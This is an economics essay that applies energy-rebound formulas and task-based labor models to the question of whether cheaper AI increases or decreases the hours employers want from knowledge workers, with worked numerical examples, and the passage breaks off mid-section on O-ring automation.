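# Energy rebound methods applied to cheaper AI and the demand for human cognitive labor

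## What rebound means for energy, and what it could mean for work

If artificial intelligence (AI) makes mental work cheaper, employers may want more human hours or fewer. A law firm that can review a contract in a quarter of the time may need fewer lawyers for its existing contracts, but it may also win enough new business at the lower price to hire more. Energy economists have studied a similar question for decades. When a machine needs less fuel for the same job, it costs less to run, so people run it more and lose part of the fuel saving. Economists call this lost part the rebound effect and have developed methods for estimating it.

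The extreme case, in which people end up using more of the resource than before, is called the Jevons paradox, a name that comes from a Victorian book about coal. The writer Cal Newport has noted a sudden increase in references to it, most of them about AI and jobs.

### Jevons's argument about coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when Britain ran on coal and people worried that its mines would run out. He called the optimists' expectation that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply "wholly a confusion of ideas". He pointed out that an industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns, and that an improvement changes both numbers.

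Jevons's main illustration was the blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, the trade becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of pig iron falls, demand rises, and the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Where coal use did not rise within the trade itself, Jevons expected the cheaper product to stimulate other trades that also burned coal.

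Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, while their total coal consumption had risen tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. It is unclear how much of that growth came from the saving in coal. Jevons quotes a passage on the iron trade from Porter's *Progress of the Nation* that credits the new smelting process with the increase only "in some part", and the tenfold figure also includes the effect of anything else that raised demand for iron in those years, such as the railways.

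Jevons confined the claim to industry. Households burned about a third of the nation's coal, and he thought that if they gave up some of the comfort of a good fire, most of the coal they saved would stay saved. Turner (2012), in *'Rebound' effects from increased energy efficiency*, complains that later writers lost this distinction, and that they measure direct responses among households and then discuss the wider economy as if firms had made the gain. A firm that becomes more efficient can sell its product for less, which lowers other firms' costs, while a household that becomes more efficient mostly has money left over. Employers who buy AI are like the ironmaster, but much of the direct evidence on rebound comes from homes and private cars.

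### Measuring the lost saving

Economists largely forgot the paradox until the 1970s, when the oil crisis led governments to demand more efficient cars and people began to ask how much fuel the rules would save (Michigan Public, 2025). Economists now define the rebound effect as the share of an expected saving that people and firms undo when they respond to the lower cost.

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give a simple example. An air conditioner uses 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year. A more efficient model would do the same cooling with 90, so the potential saving is 10 kWh. But cool air now costs less, the owner and the market respond, and electricity use creeps back up by 1 kWh. The actual saving is 9 kWh. Writing R for rebound:

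R = 1 − (actual saving / potential saving) = 1 − 9/10 = 10%

An R of zero means the whole potential saving is achieved, and an R of 100% means none of it is. Researchers don't observe the potential saving directly, so they calculate what would have been saved if people had kept using exactly as much cooling as before. Any errors in that calculation carry over into every estimate of rebound.

The formula also works best when only cost has changed. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a "zero-cost breakthrough", which makes a product more efficient without otherwise changing it, from an improvement that a policy forces on manufacturers, which may also make the product more expensive, smaller or different to use. AI seldom changes cost alone. A contract reviewed by a machine may come back sooner and contain different mistakes, so a customer who orders more reviews is responding to more than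 the price.

**Backfire** is a rebound above 100%, meaning that total use of the resource rises after people learn to use it more efficiently. If the owner of the new air conditioner ran it so much that it used 105 kWh, the actual saving would be minus 5 and R would be 150%. Jevons claimed that backfire happened with coal. Putting his Scottish figures directly into the formula gives a rebound of around 1,400%, which is a good reason not to attribute the whole rise to efficiency. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that existing research offers little support for backfire, but added that economists still know little about rebound across a whole economy, particularly where one efficiency gain leads to further inventions.

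**Direct rebound** is extra use of the service that became cheaper, such as more hours of cooling. Economists usually calculate it from the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. If an air conditioner becomes 1% more efficient, the same amount of cooling costs 1% less and takes 1% less electricity. With an ε of 0.5, people buy 0.5% more cooling, which cancels half of the potential electricity saving, so direct rebound is 50%. For small changes, backfire begins when ε passes 1, which is also the point at which a price cut makes customers spend more in total.

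**Indirect rebound** is the extra use of the resource that results when people change their spending on other goods. Someone who saves money on petrol might spend it on a flight or on books and films, and the flight burns far more fuel per dollar. The size of the effect therefore depends on what people buy with the money.

**Economy-wide rebound** is the total effect after prices, wages, investment and growth have adjusted. Cheaper energy services lower producers' costs, and new products become worth making. But Turner stresses that fuel suppliers' response to changes in demand, which she thinks most studies neglect, could hold rebound down.

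Researchers draw the lines between these parts differently, so two studies that report "indirect rebound" may have measured different things. According to Gillingham and colleagues, most studies use "indirect" only for the effect of spending the saved money, while some add the energy used to make the better equipment, and others add economy-wide effects. Turner compares three other schemes. Greening and colleagues, in 2000, used four categories, including one for changes in what consumers want. Sorrell, in 2007, defined the economy-wide effect as the sum of direct and indirect effects. Van den Bergh, in 2011, preferred a plain list of mechanisms, because economy-wide adjustment cuts across all the categories.

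### Three quantities under one name

People who speak of a Jevons paradox for AI may mean any of three separate things: that the world will use more computing, that it will use more of what computing produces, or that it will employ more people.

When writers on the AI industry discuss rebound, they usually mean growth in the use of tokens or the computing power behind them. A token is the unit of text, often a fragment of a word, in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. Torsten Slok (2026), in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, reported that an index of total spending on language models had roughly doubled since late 2025, while the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. He called this "Jevons paradox in action", although the two figures cover different periods. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, concluded that lower prices alone do little for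 revenue, because Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years earlier but prices have fallen almost as fast. Growth in tokens is only the demand side, like growth in the work that steam engines did. The chips and electricity that produce the tokens correspond to coal, and *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies the rebound argument to them. It predicts that more efficient computing will lead to more computing, on the ground that demand for models that reason at length has no natural saturation point.

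Others mean cognitive services, the finished products a customer wants, such as a reviewed contract or a working program, whoever or whatever produces them. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) contains a careful version of this claim for machine evaluation, the use of AI to check and grade work. It hypothesises that organisations will buy more evaluation in total if evaluation becomes much cheaper and faster, they have a large unmet need for it, and the surrounding costs do not dominate. The hypothesis does not predict how many human evaluators will have work, and the paper warns that rebound depends on "the boundaries of the activity being measured".

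The third quantity is human cognitive labor, the paid hours of people whose work is mainly mental. Demand for it means the hours employers want at a given wage, since pay may change when hours do not. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) uses "Jevons' Paradox for knowledge work" in a different sense, to describe someone who becomes better at one task and then spends more of the working day on it. In the paper's model, this happens only when the tasks in a job can substitute for one another. The result concerns how a worker divides the day, so employers could still cut staff even if it held in every office.

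Token use and sales of services can both grow rapidly while human hours fall. Newport discusses the possibility that one programmer can now do the work of five. Suppose that a software company delivers 100 programs a year and each takes 1,000 programmer hours. AI tools cut that to 200 hours, the company lowers its prices, and orders triple. With these invented figures, total programmer hours fall from 100,000 to 60,000 a year. Hours fall whenever orders grow by a smaller factor than output per hour.

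| Per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 1 billion | 150 billion | 150 times as many |
| Programs delivered | 100 | 300 | 3 times as many |
| Programmer hours | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40% fewer |

An investor tracking tokens or a customer counting programs would see a boom, but the programmers have lost two-fifths of their hours. The potential saving in the formula is the 80,000 hours the company would have saved if the number of programs had stayed at 100. The actual saving was 40,000 hours, so the rebound in labor is 50%. Orders would have had to grow more than fivefold for the company to want more hours than before. The rest of the text is about human hours, and uses evidence on tokens and services only where it helps explain what happens to those hours.

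### Labor in the place of coal

Public arguments about AI and jobs move freely between these quantities. Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, named the optimistic case in *The Jevons Employment Effect from AI* (2026). He wrote that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, and that the same is happening with legal, consulting and financial services. He argued that when professional work becomes cheaper, its market expands and the number of firms and workers in the field grows. In *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, the journalist Jake Angelo (2026) wrote that "labor is playing the role of coal". *The Efficiency Trap*, an investment newsletter piece from Money and Markets, similarly invited readers to replace the word "coal" with "human cognitive labor".

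Slok's evidence is weaker than his claim. His chart of the employment effect is labeled "Illustration". His other two charts use real data and show falling unemployment among young workers and a record pace of new business creation. He connects them by suggesting that recent graduates are founding companies. Angelo objects that this is about entrepreneurship, since it does not show law firms or accountants hiring more juniors. Neither series measures how many hours of legal or financial work employers want.

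In his other notes, Slok moves from the use of a service to the number of people employed in it. Slok (2026), in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer*, notes that the cost of medical scans has fallen by 70%, hospitals carry out many more of them, and radiologists' employment and pay have risen. He expects finance, consulting and law to follow. Apollo's *Excel and Jevons Paradox* (2026) defines the paradox as a rise in the total consumption of a task, but its proof is a rise in the number of accountants after Excel made financial analysis cheap. Angelo draws the opposite lesson from the same industry, arguing that accounting software "gutted bookkeeping jobs" while the industry grew, and that the growth went to a smaller number of more highly trained accountants. Both may be right about the workers they count, but neither adds the bookkeepers to the accountants, which is necessary to know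 whether cheap software raised the demand for human work in accounting.

The comparison between labor and coal is much older than AI. Jevons made it in the other direction, using labor, the case his readers already knew, to persuade them about coal. He wrote that new machinery throws people out of work "for the moment", but the cheaper products sell so well that employment eventually widens, and that seamstresses with sewing machines had often earned wages they had never thought of before. He then added that the principle applied to coal "with even greater force and distinctness" than to labor.

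One reason to accept Jevons's argument is that a better steam engine still burns coal. He knew his argument depended on this, and his next chapter disputes the idea that another source of power would soon replace coal. The argument about jobs likewise needs to address whether AI will replace human workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says the paradox can hold for labor if buyers respond to lower prices and human skills remain a necessary complement to what the machines do. AI that helps a lawyer review more contracts is like a better engine, because it still uses the lawyer's hours as fuel, while AI that reviews contracts alone is like a new fuel that replaces those hours.

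Jevons's chapter on efficiency also describes that second situation. He expected coal consumption to grow partly because cheaper steam power would take work away from sailing ships, horse-drawn ploughs and hand labor. If machine cognition is like coal, growth in its use is not evidence that employers will want more human hours, because some of the work it does may be work that people used to do.

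## The rebound formula when AI makes each worker more productive

When AI speeds up lawyers who still do the reviewing themselves, much as a better steam engine gets more work from the same coal, economists call it labor-augmenting change. Energy economists have a formula for this case that needs only two numbers, the resource's share of costs and how easily producers can replace it with something else.

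*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports field evidence from 2025 that a conversational AI assistant made office workers 15% more productive on average, and that less experienced workers gained most. The formula converts a gain like this into a change in the hours of work employers want.

### Saunders's model of energy use

In 1989 the energy researcher Harry Saunders added energy and its efficiency to a standard model of economic growth to see how much fuel better technology would save. Energy use rose with every efficiency gain he entered. He recalled in an interview, the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*, that he thought he had made a coding mistake until he worked through the mathematics and got the same result. He then learned that Leonard Brookes and Daniel Khazzoom had made related arguments ten years earlier. In *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate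 and Neoclassical Growth*, Saunders (1992) concluded that growth theory allows such an increase, called backfire, under fairly reasonable conditions, though he did not claim to have proved that it happens. In a more general version of the model, he found that the size of the rebound depends on how easily producers can swap energy for other inputs.

Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, writes the model as

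Y = f(K, A_L L, A_E E)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is hours of labor and E is energy. A_E is an index of how much work each unit of energy does. If A_E doubles, a ton of coal does what two tons did before. A_L is the same kind of index for an hour of labor. The rebound from a gain in energy efficiency is

R = 1 + dlnE / dlnA_E

The second term is the percentage change in energy use when efficiency rises by 1%. It is −1 when people achieve the whole potential saving, and positive when energy use rises, which is called backfire.

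To get a number out of this, Saunders treated capital and labor as a single bundle and assumed a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, between energy and the bundle. If σ is 0.7, producers use 0.7% more energy relative to the bundle when the price of energy relative to the bundle falls by 1%. In the short run, the producer has a fixed amount of the bundle and faces fixed prices for energy and output. Suppose that energy makes up a share s of costs and that energy efficiency rises by 1%.

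1. Each unit of energy does 1% more work, so the same work costs 1% less.
2. Producers respond by getting σ% more work out of energy for each unit of output. Any given amount of work takes 1% less energy than before, so energy per unit of output changes by σ − 1 percent. With a σ of 0.7, it falls by 0.3%.
3. The extra work also raises output. For a producer who keeps costs as low as possible, 1% more of an input adds s% to output, so σ% more work from energy adds sσ%. Larger output calls for more energy, which adds another s²σ%, and so on. The rounds add up to sσ/(1 − s) percent.
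4. Total energy use changes by the sum of these two effects, (σ − 1) + sσ/(1 − s), which simplifies to σ/(1 − s) − 1.

Adding 1 gives the short-run rebound:

R = σ/(1 − s)

With a σ of 0.7 and an energy share of 0.1, R is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. For the same economy, Stern calculates that R rises to about 0.83 in the long run, when capital can also grow. He cites research that puts σ for energy between 0.6 and 1, which would place the short-run rebound between 67% and 111%. Most of the rebound comes from step 2, because energy is a small part of the inputs to production and so output barely grows.

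### Labor in energy's place

The algebra works for any input, not only energy. If L replaces E, and capital and everything else go into the bundle, the same formula gives the rebound in hours after a labor-augmenting gain. The answer changes a lot, because labor's share of costs across an economy is more like 0.6 than 0.1.

| Effect of a 1% efficiency gain, σ = 0.7 | Energy (s = 0.1) | Labor (s = 0.6) |
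|---|---|---|
| Use per unit of output | −0.30% | −0.30% |
| Output | +0.08% | +1.05% |
| Total use | −0.22% | +0.75% |
| Rebound R | 0.78 | 1.75 |

The technology saves the same amount per unit of output in both columns. The results differ because of step 3, where each round of extra work now adds six times as much to output and a larger part of each round carries over into the next.

Whether the 1.75 applies to real workers depends on three assumptions. The first two are that the wage does not rise when employers look for more hours, and that producers can sell everything they make at the going price. Both raise the rebound. The second introduces little error for energy, because output grows by less than a tenth of a percent. For labor, output has to grow by more than the efficiency gain itself, and customers have to buy all of it without a discount. The third assumption, a fixed stock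 of offices, machines and other inputs, lowers the rebound. Without it, a producer whose costs had fallen would expand without limit, because it could buy and sell any amount at fixed prices.

A fixed wage may be a reasonable assumption for one firm, but a whole economy cannot get 0.75% more hours without raising wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, make the opposite assumption, that total hours stay the same and the wage adjusts. A 1% labor-augmenting gain then changes the wage by 1 − (capital's share/σ) percent. The wage rises when σ is larger than capital's share, 1 − s, which is the same condition as σ/(1 − s) being above 1. The same increase in labor demand therefore causes backfire in hours if the wage is fixed and a pay rise if hours are fixed. With a σ of 0.7 and a capital share of 0.4, the wage rises by about 0.43% for each 1% gain.

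Acemoglu and Restrepo place most estimates of σ between capital and labor in the range from 0.5 to 1, and capital's share between 0.3 and 0.4. R is at least 1.25 throughout those ranges, so describing AI as labor-augmenting and using this formula implies that AI raises demand for labor before any data about AI are considered. Saunders (2008), in *Fuel conserving (and using) production functions*, warned energy researchers about the same problem, showing that the choice of production function, or of a value for σ, can determine the result in advance. Sorrell (2014), in *Energy Substitution, Technical Change and Rebound Effects*, points out that the way inputs are bundled also matters, because Saunders's model gives a rebound above 100% whenever energy is first combined with capital or with labor, whatever the value of σ between the bundles.

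### One industry and its customers

A law firm or a software company faces limited demand. If every firm in an industry becomes more productive, competition lowers the price, and the extra sales depend on how customers respond. To include this response, suppose that price follows cost, that the industry can hire people and buy other inputs at going rates, and that customers' price elasticity of demand is ε.

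Output per hour rises by 1%. Labor makes up a share s of costs, so the product becomes s% cheaper and customers buy sε% more of it. Firms also change how they produce. An hour's worth of work, measured by what an hour used to yield, now costs 1% less, but the product has become s% cheaper too, so relative to the product the work is only 1 − s percent cheaper. Firms therefore use (1 − s)σ% more of it in each unit. The amount of work the industry wants grows by the sum of these, and since each hour yields 1% more, the hours it wants change by one percentage point less than that. So

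R = sε + (1 − s)σ

If labor were the only cost, s would be 1 and R would equal ε, which gives the simple rule that backfire begins when ε passes 1. When the price includes other costs, the threshold is usually higher. At a labor share of 0.6 and a σ of 0.5, hours rise only if ε is above about 1.33, because a 1% productivity gain lowers the price by only 0.6%. For an input with a share of 0.1, such as energy, and the same σ, ε would have to be above 5.5. Demand rarely responds that strongly to price, so backfire remains likelier for labor than for fuel even after the industry's price is free to fall.

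Labor economists use the same expression for the wage elasticity of labor demand, the percentage by which employers want more hours when the wage falls by 1%. *Labor Demand*, Joshua Angrist's MIT lecture notes (Angrist, 2024), calls this expression the "fundamental law of factor demand". It applies to both problems because a 1% pay cut and a 1% gain in output per hour each lower the cost of a given amount of work by 1%, and the employer then wants R% more work. After a pay cut, that takes R% more hours, but after a productivity gain each hour produces 1% more, so hours change by R − 1 percent.

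The British economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks drew four rules from this relationship, known as the Hicks-Marshall rules. Put in terms of rebound:

- R is larger when producers can more easily swap other inputs for labor (a higher σ).
- R is larger when customers respond more strongly to price (a higher ε).
- R is larger when the industry can get more of the other inputs without bidding up their prices.
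- A larger labor share raises R if ε is greater than σ, and lowers it if ε is smaller.

Easy substitution (a high σ) helps workers in this model because the worker's hour became cheaper, so employers substitute toward it and away from other inputs. If the machine's hour had become cheaper instead, a high σ would hurt workers.

Because the two quantities are equal, decades of research on how employers respond to wages can serve as evidence on rebound in labor. For example, Angrist estimated Israeli employers' demand for Palestinian workers, many of them day laborers in farming and construction, using sudden changes in how many could get to work during the Intifada. Demand was surprisingly inelastic, meaning that employers changed the workers' hours by a smaller percentage than the wage changed. If the same elasticity applied to a labor-augmenting gain, R would be below 1, and a tool that made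 these workers more productive would have reduced the hours employers offered them. But a wage elasticity for one group in one place is a weak guide to demand for lawyers or programmers, and employers may not respond to faster workers as they do to cheaper ones, particularly if speed also changes the quality of the work.

### A worked example

Suppose that labor makes up 60% of an industry's costs, that σ is 0.5, and that AI raises what each worker produces in an hour by 10%. If the industry sold the same amount and produced it the same way, it would need about 9% fewer hours, which is the potential saving. The table shows what happens instead when customers respond weakly to price and when they respond strongly.

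| | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the product | −5.5% | −5.5% |
| Units sold | +4.6% | +8.9% |
| Hours per unit | −7.3% | −7.3% |
| Total hours | −3.0% | +0.9% |
| R = 0.6ε + 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.10 |

With an ε of 0.8, the rebound cancels about two-thirds of the saving, and the industry needs 3% fewer hours. With an ε of 1.5, it needs about 1% more. If the gain were 15%, as in the field evidence on the AI assistant, hours would fall by about 4.4% with the lower ε or rise by 1.3% with the higher one. These changes are small compared with predictions of mass hiring and mass layoffs, and their sign depends almost entirely on ε, which cannot be derived from theory.

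The third row of the table shows why ordinary statistics can understate rebound. Hours per unit fell by 7.3% instead of 9% because firms also shifted toward the labor that had become a better buy. A researcher who used the industry's output per hour to measure the efficiency gain would therefore underestimate both the potential saving and the rebound. Stern makes this criticism of energy studies that measure efficiency by the fall in energy per dollar of output, and thinks they probably miss most of the rebound. For AI, a trial that gives a tool to some workers and compares them with colleagues doing the same job provides a better estimate of A_L than an industry's productivity figures do.

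### What the model leaves out

The industry formula assumes that offices, managers, software and everything else can expand as fast as sales do. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, set out Hicks's more general version, which adds the supply elasticity of the other inputs, written e:

R = [σ(ε + e) + es(ε − σ)] / [ε + e − s(ε − σ)]

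When e is infinite, this becomes sε + (1 − s)σ. When e is zero and customers will take any amount at a fixed price, it becomes σ/(1 − s), so both formulas are special cases of the same one. In the worked example with an ε of 1.5, setting e to zero lowers R from 1.10 to 0.83. The industry would then demand about 1.6% fewer hours before it could expand, and more hours than it started with afterward.

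Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, center their model on delay. Unlike in Saunders's model, their AI does tasks itself and needs some human review, but the lesson about timing carries over. When the gain arrives suddenly, paid hours fall by 4.6% at once because existing products take time to grow. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. They recover partly through new products, which the industry formula ignores because it follows one product with one demand curve. Esposito and Zhang find that US firms that entered in 1978 or later held 42% of payroll by 1998. People in the model can also choose to work less as they grow richer. In the main version, a 1% rise in consumption reduces the hours people offer at a given wage by about 0.3%, and the strength of this effect determines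 whether total hours end up higher or lower in the long run.

Large gains cause a different problem for the formula. Chirinko and Mallick show that Hicks treated cost shares as constant, but they change whenever σ is not 1. If σ is below 1, labor's share shrinks as labor becomes more productive, and each further gain lowers the price by less. If σ stays at 0.5 and ε at 1.5 in the worked example while AI keeps improving, hours rise by about 4% until output per hour reaches 2.25 times its starting level. Hours then fall, returning to their starting level when output per hour has grown fivefold and reaching 9% below it when output per hour has grown tenfold. An industry could therefore hire more people during the early years of AI and fewer later, even if nothing changed except that AI kept improving. A forecaster who projected the early hiring forward would wrongly predict continued growth.

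The formula also leaves out what employers pay for AI tools. If they pay for each worker who uses one, that cost should be added to the wage. In the worked example with an ε of 1.5, a tool that costs more than about 0.8% of pay, or about $800 a year for a worker who costs $100,000, would turn the small rise in hours into a fall. A tool that costs 4% of pay would cut hours by about 3%, because the product's price falls by less while each worker still produces 10% more. Cheaper tokens therefore affect the result even if nobody's productivity changes, because they lower the cost of the tool. Sorrell also notes, in the case of energy, that new technologies often improve several inputs at once. Saunders found that efficiency gains in any of the other inputs always raised energy use in his model. The equivalent for labor would be that better offices, software and machines raise demand for the people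 who work with them.

The production function treats labor, L, as hours of one uniform kind, but AI does not help all workers in the same way. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that employment and pay can move in opposite directions, depending on which parts of a job a technology removes. Technology removed the inexpert parts of proofreading, such as laying the proof beside the copy on a reading board, and left proofreaders to find and correct errors. There are now fewer proofreaders, and their relative wages have risen. There were far more taxi drivers in 2018 than in 2000, and their relative wages were lower, which is the pattern Autor and Thompson expect when a job needs less expertise and more people can do it. A model with one σ and one wage cannot reproduce both outcomes.

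Proofreaders did not just get faster at everything they used to do, and neither will most people who work with AI. This is one reason Acemoglu and Restrepo reject labor-augmenting change as a description of automation. The other is that such change almost always implies higher wages, whereas their research on robots found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*. The formulas σ/(1 − s) and sε + (1 − s)σ apply only while the person still does the work. For a tool that takes over whole tasks, they need a term for the hours that disappear.

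## The formula when AI takes over whole tasks

If AI reviews a contract without a lawyer, it replaces the lawyer's hours instead of making them more productive. The closest case in energy is a power company that switches from coal to gas. How much coal it still burns depends on the price of gas and on how easily gas plants can replace coal plants. Energy economists measure the effect of the gas price on coal use with a cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in the use of one input when the price of another changes by 1%.

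### Switching from coal to gas

Between 2008 and 2009, the cost of natural gas delivered to power plants in the South Atlantic states fell by 34%, while the cost of coal rose by 13%. Generators there produced 21% more electricity from gas and 18% less from coal. The US Energy Information Administration thinks the change in relative prices was probably one of the main causes of this shift (*Fuel Competition in Power Generation and Elasticities of Substitution*, 2012).

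A quick way to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, is to divide the percentage change in relative fuel use by the percentage change in relative price. Coal became about 71% more expensive relative to gas, and generators used about 48% more gas relative to coal, which gives a σ of around 0.7. EIA warns against this shortcut. With monthly national data, it gives an average of 1.5, a median of 0.32 and some negative values, because other things also affect which plants run. In hot months, for example, generators use gas plants to meet peak demand even if gas is expensive. EIA instead estimates σ with a statistical model of each fuel's share of costs, which accounts for the total amount of electricity, the time of year and fuel use in the previous period. With data for 2005 to 2010, it found a σ of only 0.14 between coal and gas, and of 1.9 between gas and petroleum.

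The cross-price elasticity is σ times the cost share of the fuel whose price changed. If gas makes up 30% of fuel costs and σ is 0.14, a 10% fall in the price of gas reduces the coal burned for a given amount of electricity by about 0.4%.

The calculation holds the amount of electricity constant, as nearly all of this research does. *Interfuel Substitution* (Stern, 2009) combined 46 studies of switching among coal, oil, gas and electricity. Most of them covered only how firms divide a fixed quantity of energy among fuels, so they leave out the extra output that customers buy when a cheaper fuel makes that output cheaper. The optimistic case for jobs depends entirely on that extra output. Stern also found that substitution looks easier within a single industry than across an economy, and that comparisons between places or firms at one moment give much larger elasticities than studies that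 follow one series over time. An estimate of σ from comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not may therefore be too high.

To estimate σ between people and AI in the same way, a researcher would need to know how many human hours and how much machine cognition go into the same service at different relative prices. Fuel prices vary by region and month, but AI companies mostly publish one price list for everybody, so much of the useful variation would have to come from wages.

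### When cheaper machines raise the demand for people

The full effect on hours includes both the switching and the extra sales. As before, the wage is fixed and the product price follows cost. The industry can buy as much machine cognition as it wants at a price p_M, which falls by 1%. Machine cognition makes up a share s_M of costs.

1. The product becomes s_M% cheaper, so customers buy εs_M% more of it.
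2. The wage has not changed, so labor is now s_M% more expensive relative to the product. Firms use σs_M% less of it in each unit.
3. Total hours change by the difference, s_M(ε − σ) percent.

Economists usually write the result as the response to a rise in the machine's price, which reverses the sign:

dlnL / dln(p_M) = s_M(σ − ε)

Angrist lists this standard result beside the fundamental law of factor demand. Cheaper machines raise the demand for labor only if ε is greater than σ. For example, if machine cognition makes up 10% of an industry's costs and its price falls by 10%, the product becomes about 1% cheaper. If ε is 0.8, sales rise by 0.8%. If σ is 0.5, hours per unit fall by 0.5%, so the industry needs 0.3% more hours of labor. If σ is 1.5, hours per unit fall by 1.5%, so the industry needs 0.7% fewer. A high σ hurts workers here, although it helped them in the labor-augmenting formula.

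Public discussion of AI and jobs usually relies on a simpler rule, that a fall in price leads to more hiring if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and to displacement if it is below 1. Imas and Shukla (2026) state this rule in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* and illustrate it with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine people.

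The arithmetic is right for calculators that cost nothing but labor. For a cheaper machine, though, the threshold for ε is σ instead of 1, so the rule can be wrong in either direction. With an ε of 0.8 and a σ of 0.5, it predicts job losses where the industry would hire. With an ε of 1.2 and a σ of 1.5, it predicts hiring where the industry would cut hours. The rule is correct if σ is exactly 1 or if AI makes the workers and the machines more productive by the same percentage. In the second case, the σ terms in the two formulas cancel, and hours change by ε − 1 percent for each 1% gain.

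All of this assumes that customers receive the saving. If a firm keeps its price the same and takes the saving as profit, its sales do not grow, and only the switching in step 2 remains.

### A service made of ten tasks

The cross-price formula describes small changes in the price of machines. As an example of AI taking over a large part of a job at once, suppose a service consists of ten tasks that each take a person the same amount of time. Every customer needs all ten, and AI takes over four of them.

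Each unit of the service now takes 60% of the hours it used to, so sales must grow by two-thirds for employment to stay the same. Whether they grow that much depends on ε and on how far the price falls. If machines are free and labor was the whole cost, the price falls by 40%, and employment breaks even at an ε of 1. If the machines cost a fifth of the labor they replace, unit cost falls only to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the break-even ε is ln 0.6 / ln 0.68, or about 1.32. The table shows other cases and how hours would change if ε were 1.2.

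| Tasks AI takes over | Labor's share of cost at the start | Machine cost relative to labor replaced | New unit cost | Break-even ε | Change in hours at ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All | Free | 0.60 | 1.00 | +11% |
| 4 | All | One-fifth | 0.68 | 1.32 | −5% |
| 4 | Half | Free | 0.80 | 2.29 | −22% |
| 4 | Half | One-fifth | 0.84 | 2.93 | −26% |
| 4 | All | Nine-tenths | 0.96 | 12.5 | −37% |
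| 9 | All | One-fifth | 0.28 | 1.81 | −54% |
| 10 | All | One-fifth | 0.20 | None | −100% |

An ε of 1.2 satisfies the popular rule in every row, but total hours rise only in the first. The price falls proportionally less than the hours per unit because it still has to cover the machines and costs that AI does not affect, such as office rent and insurance. The worst result for four tasks comes from a machine that is barely cheaper than the worker. It removes as many hours per unit as a free machine would, but it hardly lowers the price, so customers buy little more.

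In the last row, AI does all ten tasks, so each unit takes no human hours, and total hours stay at zero however much sales grow.

A further fall in machine prices can also restore some of the lost hours. In the second row, suppose the price of the machines halves, to a tenth of the cost of the labor they replaced, and AI still does the same four tasks. Unit cost falls from 0.68 to 0.64, and hours go from 5% below their starting level to 2.5% above it. No more tasks move from people to AI, so σ is effectively zero, and any extra sales create extra work for people. In practice, cheaper tokens may also lead the firm to give AI a fifth task. A σ estimated from real data would combine the two responses.

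Human review of the machine's work makes little difference to total hours. If checking took a tenth of the time that the four tasks used to take, hours per unit would rise from 0.60 to 0.64, but the cost of the service would also rise, from 0.68 to 0.72. At an ε of 1.2, total hours would still fall by about 5%.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo built their task model to separate these effects. In it, production consists of a range of tasks, and firms assign each one to labor or to capital, which includes software. Automation moves the boundary between the two. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) distinguishes three consequences.

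The **displacement effect** is labor's loss of the tasks that capital takes over. The **productivity effect** is the extra demand for labor in the remaining tasks as output gets cheaper and grows. The **reinstatement effect** comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

In the simplest version of the model, the fraction of their money that customers spend on each task doesn't change with its price. Total pay is then the fraction of tasks that people do multiplied by the value of output. If people go from doing all ten tasks to doing six, as in the ten-task service, output has to grow by two-thirds to restore total pay. The displacement effect is the same however much cheaper the machine is than the worker, while the productivity effect grows with the saving. Economists call technologies that replace people but save little "so-so" automation, as in the fifth row of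 the table.

According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation always reduces labor's share of what an industry produces, and it may reduce the demand for labor even while productivity rises. New tasks always raise both. When they applied the model to industry data, they attributed the slower growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their decomposition describes past changes, so it can't be used to predict how many new tasks AI will create, and neither can an elasticity. Neither s_M(σ − ε) nor the break-even calculation includes new tasks, so forecasting with only those formulas means assuming that there will be none.

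Autor and Thompson describe automation in standard task models as "first-order bad, second-order okay", because the loss of tasks is direct and the gain in productivity follows from it. Their own model makes the optimistic assumption that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, which rules out the case where customers already have enough. It also makes the pessimistic assumption that the supply of capital is fixed. If firms could obtain unlimited capital at a constant price, all the benefits of automation would eventually go to workers. Assuming fixed capital may be too pessimistic for AI, at least in the long run, since firms keep building data centers. Assuming elastic demand may be too optimistic for a service such as tax filing, which most people need once a year.

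### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

The ten-task service has another unrealistic feature: the worker does the remaining six tasks exactly as before. In many jobs the time that AI frees would improve the rest of the work. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model this case. The name comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who took it from the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an O-ring job, one badly done task spoils the whole product, so output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together:

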